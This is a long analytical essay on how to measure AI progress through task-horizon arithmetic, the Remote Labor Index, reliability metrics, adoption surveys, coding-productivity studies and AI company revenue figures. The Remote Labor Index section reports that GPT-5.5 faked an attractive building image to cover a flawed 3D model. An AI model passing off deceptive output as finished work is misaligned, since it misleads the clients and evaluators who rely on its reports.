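Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The calculation below uses OpenAI's two task-length bins to show how the horizon could grow so slowly even though success rates roughly doubled. It is only an illustration, because it relies on four published percentages and assumes that METR's logistic curve also fits real work.

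1. **Give each bin one length.** The geometric midpoint of 2 and 4 hours is √8, or 2.83 hours. For 4 and 8 hours it is √32, or 5.66 hours, exactly twice as long.
2. **Convert the success rates to log-odds.** March gives −1.21 and −1.90, and October gives −0.16 and −0.62.
3. **Find the slope.** Doubling the task length lowered the log-odds by 0.69 in March but by only 0.46 in October. Dividing by ln 2 gives slopes of 1.00 and 0.66.
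4. **Find where each line crosses 50%.** The log-odds there are zero. The March line reaches zero at 51 minutes and the October line at 133 minutes, or 2.2 hours.
5. **Find where each line crosses 80%.** The log-odds there are 1.39. Dividing by the slope and taking the exponential shows that the 80% horizon is 4.0 times shorter than the 50% horizon in March and 8.1 times shorter in October.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
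|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

One writer can therefore say that the horizon at OpenAI doubles every five months, and another that it is nearly flat, even though both are describing the same agents. In log-odds, success rates rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the October line is less steep than the March line. It is well above the March line at several hours but only slightly above it at 15 minutes.

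The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% figures, because they lie far below the task lengths in the data. The shortest task in either bin takes 2 hours, more than seven times as long as the October 80% horizon. If the October success rate on 4–8 hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, almost twice the March value. If it had been 37%, the 80% horizon would have been under 10 minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

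OpenAI's results for shorter tasks are the right check on this illustration. The two lines imply that success on 20-minute tasks rose from 72% in March to 78% in October. If the real increase was larger, the 80% horizon grew faster than the table suggests. Naam also estimates about 16 minutes, but the match is partly luck because he reached that figure after an upward adjustment. OpenAI's unadjusted rates must therefore imply a somewhat shorter horizon than the illustration does.

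Failures unrelated to task length could also make the 80% horizon look flat. Suppose one request in ten was impossible to complete because it was ambiguous or a tool was broken. Dividing all four success rates by 0.9 gives the success rates on the other requests. The 80% horizon then rises from 15 to 26 minutes, a rate of doubling every nine months. This supports Naam's view that the horizon is low, since 26 minutes is still a short task, but not his view that it has barely grown. He writes that such uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

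The growth claim therefore needs more months of data and the results for short tasks. Two months earlier, Naam (2026) had warned in the essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

OpenAI's researchers know AI well enough to choose tasks that suit it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that other people have already bought. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work.

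An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit.

| Agent | Automation rate |
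|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its 16% score corresponds to 35 successes, while the best agent at the benchmark's launch had 6. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%. Treating the projects as a random sample gives 95% intervals of roughly 1–5% for the launch result and 12–22% for Fable 5, so chance can't explain the improvement.

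The test conditions changed along with the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that the newer harness includes a second agent that acts as a demanding client. This agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other new models $50, because Fable's tokens cost more. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is therefore a gain for complete agent systems, and some of it comes from the harness.

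Sceptics and enthusiasts can both cite these results accurately, because Fable 5, the best agent in them, failed about five projects out of six but had a success rate more than six times the record from eight months before. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best success rate may now be different.

A single time horizon also can't describe work as varied as these projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but 新智元 reports that longer projects on this index were not generally harder for AI. A model that can write software for hours may be unable to produce a good ring design that takes a jeweller much less time.

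The most useful finding for interpreting OpenAI's data is that AI judges scored work far too leniently when the Center for AI Safety tested whether they could replace its human evaluators. They ranked the models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the human evaluators' figure and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it.

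OpenAI's classifier could make similar mistakes. Its task is easier because a training run either starts or crashes, and OpenAI counted only tasks with an outcome it could clearly identify. But research code can run and still be wrong, and TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. If newer agents make more convincing mistakes, the measured success rate will also rise faster than the real one. Having people review a few hundred randomly chosen sessions from March and October would show how large the error is. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also bias the rates, because the results that are hardest to judge probably come from the messiest tasks.

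### Does an agent succeed twice?

Users can't tell from an average success rate which attempts will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts at a task. An agent gets 1 for a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

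Take two invented agents with the same accuracy, each making many attempts at ten tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on four | Succeeds 60% of the time on every task |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Success in all five attempts | 60% | 8% |

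An employer can give Agent A the six tasks it can do and keep the other four. Agent B needs supervision on every task, but it is more useful to someone who can try each task five times and easily recognise a good answer.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 airline tasks in which an earlier study had found no errors. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

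Many also remained sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" might work where "end my plan" did not. They coped better with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This limits how far users can rely on an agent to ask for help when it needs it.

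These results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds. They are weaker evidence that agents have become only slightly more useful, because an agent can score well on consistency by failing predictably. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 3%. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before the frontier models of autumn 2026.

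### How reliable is reliable enough?

The right success threshold depends on how much effort it takes to check the agent's work and what happens when a mistake gets through. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, but 80% would be just as arbitrary.

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, briefing the agent and checking its work takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task anyway, so the expected time with the agent is c + (1 − p)T. This is less than T when p is greater than c/T. The calculation ignores the agent's fee and assumes that the person catches every mistake.

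- For a three-hour task that takes 30 minutes to brief and check, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. OpenAI's agents had already passed that bar in March, with 23%.
- If checking the same task takes two hours, the bar is 67%, and the October success rate of 46% is too low.
- If nobody checks, the cost of errors sets the bar. A refund system that saves $5 when it is right and loses $200 when it is wrong breaks even at 97.6%.

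The low bar in the first case helps explain why researchers can value agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal OpenAI poll preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll is small and the respondents' employer sells the product, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

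An agent needs a higher success rate when its reviewer misses some failures. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, about 10% of the accepted work will be wrong. With a 90% success rate and the same reviewer, about 1% will be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

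People who worry about misuse need a much lower success threshold. An attacker who can try repeatedly, and who loses little when an attempt fails, may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. A horizon at 80% success suits an employer who wants to let an agent work unsupervised, but it would badly understate this danger.

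## Adoption figures and what users produce

Adoption figures count the firms and workers who have decided that AI succeeds often enough to be worth using. They are popular in arguments about progress because they are easy to understand. But a company that "uses AI" may have bought a few licences last week or rebuilt its work around the technology.

Adoption can mean having access to a tool, having used it at all, using it often, or using it in a way that changes what people produce, and the share of users shrinks at each level. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88% of small businesses had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners, all alumni of the bank's training programme. The survey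 found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. A writer could therefore report small-business adoption as nearly 90% or as 15%, depending on the definition.

The result also depends on whether the survey counts firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of those workers probably use it without their employer's knowledge. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. If one firm with 90 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use it, but that one firm employs half of all the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the national rate from 18%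 to 32%.

### Why use lags behind capability

A better model changes people's work only after somebody has paid for it and staff have changed their habits. A hospital or bank may also need legal advice on which records it can put into the system, and reorganising the work can take longer still. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) cites the economist Paul David, who found that electricity raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it appeared. Owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the factory arranged as before, and the large gains came when they redesigned it.

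Firms also plan ahead. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans to use AI with their later use. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did. If firms plan six months ahead, today's adoption mostly reflects the models available when they made those plans.

Adoption can keep rising while capability stays the same. Suppose that 20% of firms use AI and 60% would benefit from today's models. Each quarter, 5% of the firms that would benefit but don't yet use AI start using it. Adoption rises from 20% to 27.4% in a year, although the models have not improved. Now suppose that a much better model comes out on the first day, and 80% of firms would benefit from it. Adoption rises by 3 points in the first quarter instead of 2, a difference that a survey could easily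 miss. Even after a year, adoption is only 31.1%, compared with 27.4% without the new model.

Adoption can also stall while capability rises. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces a September 2025 chart in which AI use among the largest American firms appears to fall from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The record score on Epoch's capabilities index was rising at its average rate at the time.

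### What changed in the Census survey

That chart used the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks, so a factory that used AI only for marketing could reasonably have answered no. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports that in one survey 83.8% of firms answered no and 6.5% weren't sure, which leaves 9.7% that answered yes.

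In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about "any of its business functions" instead, and 17.3% answered yes. Nearly all of this jump came from the new wording. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits a pace of 4.4 percentage points a year to the last part of the old series. The last period on the old question ended on 5 October, and the first on the new one ended six weeks later, on 16 November. At Poleg's pace, adoption would have grown by half a point in that time, so the other seven points or so don't represent firms that had just started to use AI.

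The rise since then is a trend, because the question stayed the same until October 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who republishes the Bureau's results, gives 21.8% for late July and 24.6% for early October. Each firm answers only once every twelve weeks, so neighbouring results come from different firms. Averages of six surveys in a row smooth out those differences:

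| Six surveys ending | Average share using AI | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 0.15 |

Adoption sped up during 2026 on either scale. The U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample every year, and its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* gives 26 July as the end of the old one, so the last increase needs some caution. But the share rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% at the changeover, so the new sample probably didn't create the trend.

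It is harder to say why adoption sped up. Better models, lower prices or firms copying their competitors could each explain it. The survey also can't show how much firms use AI. It counts a shop whose owner once asked a chatbot to word an advertisement the same as a company that has handed its customer service to agents.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October, after an executive order renamed the technology. It began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small overall fall does not indicate that firms were giving up AI.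 The timing makes the new name a plausible cause of the uncertainty, but nobody has established that it was.

The latest result, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 2.6 times the 9.7% recorded in 2025, little more than a year earlier. About half of that 15-point increase comes from the change of wording in November 2025, so a headline comparing the two figures would overstate the growth in adoption.

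### A billion users and a flat profit line

OpenAI's user counts don't depend on survey wording, but only the company can check them. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly ChatGPT user counts OpenAI has announced: 800 million in October 2025, over 900 million in February 2026, over 1 billion at the end of August and 1.2 billion by the autumn. By these counts, ChatGPT took more than ten months after October 2025 to add 200 million weekly users, then about two months to add another 200 million.

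Capability followed a different timetable from adoption. Hess (2026) notes in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that one billion weekly users had been a target for the end of 2025. Someone who judged AI by that missed target would have seen a slowdown in the first half of 2026, when Epoch's index showed none. On the later burst, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* quotes an OpenAI manager who said that over the past year people had begun to use ChatGPT to look up people, places and products, which models could already do in 2025.

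The definition of a user can change too. In June OpenAI announced one billion *monthly* users, a count that includes people who open ChatGPT once in four weeks. On 2 December it announced more than 1.2 billion *weekly* users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Treating the two figures as one series understates the growth. But OpenAI had already given a figure of 1.2 billion in late September, and the numbers are too round to show whether growth has continued since.

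ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paid consumer and business users, up from about 59 million in February. This is an increase of about 70%, while weekly users rose by about a third. Paying for a product is better evidence that people find it useful than opening it once a week, but companies can buy seats that their staff hardly use.

Firms' use of agents also rose, but only among larger ones. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, although they could buy the same much-improved models.

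"Scaling" agents can mean using them in a very limited way. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 36% of its 1,719 respondents worked for large organisations. Combining this group with the other respondents, about 28% were scaling agents somewhere, but no more than 12% were doing so in any single business function, and 3% in manufacturing.

In McKinsey's August report, 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit. The previous edition had 39%, according to IT Brief Australia, and McKinsey treats the share as unchanged. With 1,719 responses, chance alone could move the figure by two points, even if the respondents were a random sample of firms. The lack of change is weak evidence about capability, because an agent that works well in one department may not visibly change a large company's profit, and its costs may cancel out its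 savings. The survey also doesn't support the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, since 37% is a much larger share than that claim implies.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during that time, they would gain only 1.5 hours, or under 4% of a 40-hour week, which few people would notice in a firm's results. 24 Chasa reports that the October revision found 78% of firms using AI and a gain of 0.2% a year in productivity growth. Part of the rise from 69% may come from the wider sample, which by then covered seven countries.

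### From code written to software used

Software is the easiest place to follow AI from use to output, because programmers' tools log nearly every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

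Ten months later, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. This later gain is less certain, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate gains that grow over time.

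The company wasn't typical. It had promised to double a number that developers can inflate by splitting work into smaller pull requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work. The company also put no limit on spending, and spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and colleagues accepted these as often as the others. The tools could therefore write ordinary commercial code by the spring of 2026, at least in newer projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where chance could explain the gain. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on mature projects.

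The study can't show how much each new model contributed. He and colleagues looked for jumps in the company's output after three major releases and, as a check, after an invented release in August 2025. The estimated effect of the invented release was as large as those of the real ones. Output rose for many months as staff used AI more, so almost any date in that period would look like a turning point.

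Reviewers became the bottleneck because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers took over much of the work. Since the total had also tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage to the code would not show up in that measure.

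He and colleagues stop at the pull request. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the chain further, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. These are their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

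| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The headline gain of 180% in coding activity is the increase in commits. Finished versions of software rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3), where A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1.

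With the same human effort, output rises by 24% when there is 2.8 times as much code and by 26% when there is 5.6 times as much. Even unlimited code would add hardly anything more. In such a system, AI could become twice as productive at writing code without a visible change in releases, so a flat number of releases is not evidence that coding models have stopped improving. Releases would rise if AI also took over review, or if firms hired more reviewers.

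The last constraint is how much people use new software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, though the size of the increase varied. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. People also have limited time for apps, however good the apps are. Most software that companies write for their own use never appears in these marketplaces, so the study may miss some of AI's most valuable results.

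### Which adoption figures would reveal a better model

Counts of people with access are the least informative adoption figures. Mediasat reports that OpenAI now switches on its dots, personal agents that run all the time, by default for large corporate customers, at no extra cost until 13 January 2027. The number of people with a dot will therefore jump this winter even if the model behind it stays the same. ChatGPT's weekly users and the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question are only slightly more informative, because neither figure changes when a person or firm that already uses AI starts using it for harder work.

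Adoption figures are more informative when they exceed firms' own plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, at most 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. The difference is small, but it suggests that something changed after the firms made their plans, and better models are one possible cause.

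The best evidence of more capable models would come from work where people had tried AI and found it inadequate. If developers at the company in He and colleagues' study began to gain as much in their old code as in their new code, with the same budget and about the same amount of use, a more capable model would be the most likely reason. It would also be the most likely reason if a firm reduced human checking of agents' work and found no more faults a year later. An early sign of a plateau would be experienced users getting no more done with each new model than with the last, even on work where reviewers or customers don't limit their output.

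## Revenue, prices and investment as indicators

Revenue is worth watching partly because it can reflect changes that adoption surveys miss. When a firm starts giving AI harder work, its bill will probably change even though its survey answer doesn't. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can tune a model to a test, but can't easily get thousands of customers to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because open models that anyone can run keep prices down.

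Anthropic suits this argument better than most companies. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. These customers can cut their bills within days if a model disappoints them. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Curiosity or advertising might explain a first purchase, but they are unlikely to explain such a large increase in spending.

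The objection to using revenue as an indicator is that it is price multiplied by quantity, which can both change while the model stays the same. Many of the figures in the news also aren't revenue.

### Run rates and accounts

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

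A hypothetical company that earns $100 million in usage fees every 28 days has an annual run rate of $1.3 billion. If a customer's large one-off project raises revenue to $150 million in one period, the run rate jumps by 50% to $1.95 billion, but revenue for the year is $1.35 billion, less than 4% above normal. Four weeks later the run rate falls back by a third, which could be misreported as a collapse in demand.

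Steady growth also raises the run rate above annual revenue. If usage fees rise by 10% every 28 days, the run rate at the end of the year is about 1.7 times that year's revenue.

Readers can check the run rates Anthropic had announced against the prospectus it published in October 2026, before its share listing. The first three run rates in this table come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The fourth is a press figure from August that Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* discusses.

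| Run rate | Revenue in that quarter's accounts | Quarter multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, August 2025 | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion |
| $47 billion, late May 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion |
| $65 billion, reported in August 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion |

The run rates describe the current pace of revenue well but are a poor guide to a year's total. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, about half the run rate at the end of that year. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited. Nobody outside the company has verified the run rate, which was $81 billion on 31 October.

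OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so most of its recent figures come from leaks.

| Figure for OpenAI | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Run rate of $10 billion, June 2025 | OpenAI's own statement |
| Run rate of $70 billion, autumn 2026 | Press reports, which the Financial Times then corrected to about $50 billion |
| Revenue of $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | An unnamed person familiar with a presentation to investors |
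| Run rate of about $50 billion, end of November 2026 | A news report that names no source |

The first figure comes from Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a reprinted Reuters story, and the second from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The third comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Bloomberg later reported the same amount in a story carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, but Bloomberg and The Information may have relied on the same person. The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

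Readers can check leaked figures against each other with arithmetic. A run rate of $70 billion at the end of September implies revenue of about $5.8 billion that month. If revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, July and August averaged only $2.1 billion each. Revenue would then have fallen below its spring level and nearly tripled in a month, which is hard to believe. With steady growth of 50% a quarter, the September run rate would be about $45 billion, reasonably close to the corrected figure.

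Quarterly revenue also keeps growing for a while after the annualized run rate levels off. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. If it stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, up 25% from the third quarter.

The two companies are also hard to compare because they have historically calculated revenue differently. When a cloud company resells access to a model for $100 and keeps $20, the developer can record $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost (gross accounting) or record only $80 as revenue (net accounting). Futurum Group wrote before the prospectus came out that Anthropic's gross accounting inflated its figures relative to companies that report net. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came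 through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. If they kept a fifth of that revenue (a hypothetical share), net accounting would lower Anthropic's total by about 10%.

### What else moves revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued that monthly revenue hardly grew from July to September. The monthly figures are his own estimates, since Anthropic doesn't publish monthly accounts. The Irish Times quotes his estimates of monthly growth as 88% in February and 4% in September.

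AI models kept improving during Anthropic's weak quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weakness partly to the arrival of GPT-6 Astra in September and partly to users' dislike of several Claude models. Customers compare a model with the alternatives, so a company can lose revenue because a competitor's model improved. Similarly, once several companies or a free open model can do a task, competition lowers the price anyone can charge for it, even though AI does the task as well as before.

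Big customers have their own reasons to spend less. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft have been steering staff from Claude towards in-house tools, and that many firms now limit how much their engineers spend on AI. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so a purchasing decision by one of them can noticeably change its growth rate.

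Some revenue is weak evidence of how useful a model is for ordinary work. *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from companies that use Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic is trying to stop them, and if it succeeds, its revenue will fall without any change in Claude.

According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, 26 times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Payments to the companies that resell Claude probably rise automatically with sales, so the increase in spending doesn't prove that salespeople caused the revenue growth.

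Computing supply limits revenue too. A company that lacks the chips to meet demand earns more when a new data centre opens, even if its model is a year old. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing as fast as it did in early 2026, because there was not enough computing power to serve the demand.

Investors also pay for part of what customers receive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report, again from an unnamed source, that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that spending presumably went on research and training, so the loss doesn't show that each answer sells below cost. But if OpenAI had to cover all its costs from sales, it would have to charge more or offer less, and some customers would leave. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567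 million on revenue of $17 billion, so this concern about investor funding applies much less to its figures.

Revenue recovered in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in a month. Mowshowitz had expected a strong fourth quarter because of the new Claude Opus 5.5. The end of the summer lull would also explain the rise, and a single 28-day window isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

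These influences make revenue a bad measure of small or short-term changes in capability, but it is better evidence of large ones. Sales effort and new data centres could not plausibly have raised revenue from $1.2 billion in half a year to $16.3 billion unless customers also found the product much more useful. The surge also followed the spread of a coding agent, a kind of product that hardly worked two years earlier.

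### Two steady companies, one accelerating total

In spring 2026, Todd added up the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini because its share of Google's revenue is hard to isolate. The total grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026. Growth appeared to accelerate as Anthropic's share of the total increased. Todd pointed out that OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

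Two invented companies show how this happens. A triples its revenue every year and B multiplies its revenue by ten. Neither ever speeds up.

| Year | A ($ million) | B ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9 times |

The growth factor of the total is the average of the two companies' growth factors, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year. In year 1 that is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7. By the start of year 3, B has 55% of the revenue, which raises the average to 6.9. Total growth would keep accelerating until B had nearly all the revenue, but it could never exceed B's own growth. Using the year 0 weights throughout removes the effect of B's rising share and gives a factor of 3.7 every year.

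Anthropic's accounts fit the invented company B quite well. Its revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 12.3 times its level a year earlier. Year-over-year growth therefore accelerated little.

Annualised growth rates are more extreme when they are calculated from shorter periods. Todd wrote that Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, based on a tripling in one quarter. In the accounts, first-quarter revenue was 2.3 times that of the previous quarter, which annualises to 29 times. The tripling compares the pace of revenue at the end of each quarter, while the accounts compare averages over each quarter. Annualising raises both figures to the fourth power, so a moderate difference between them becomes a very large one.

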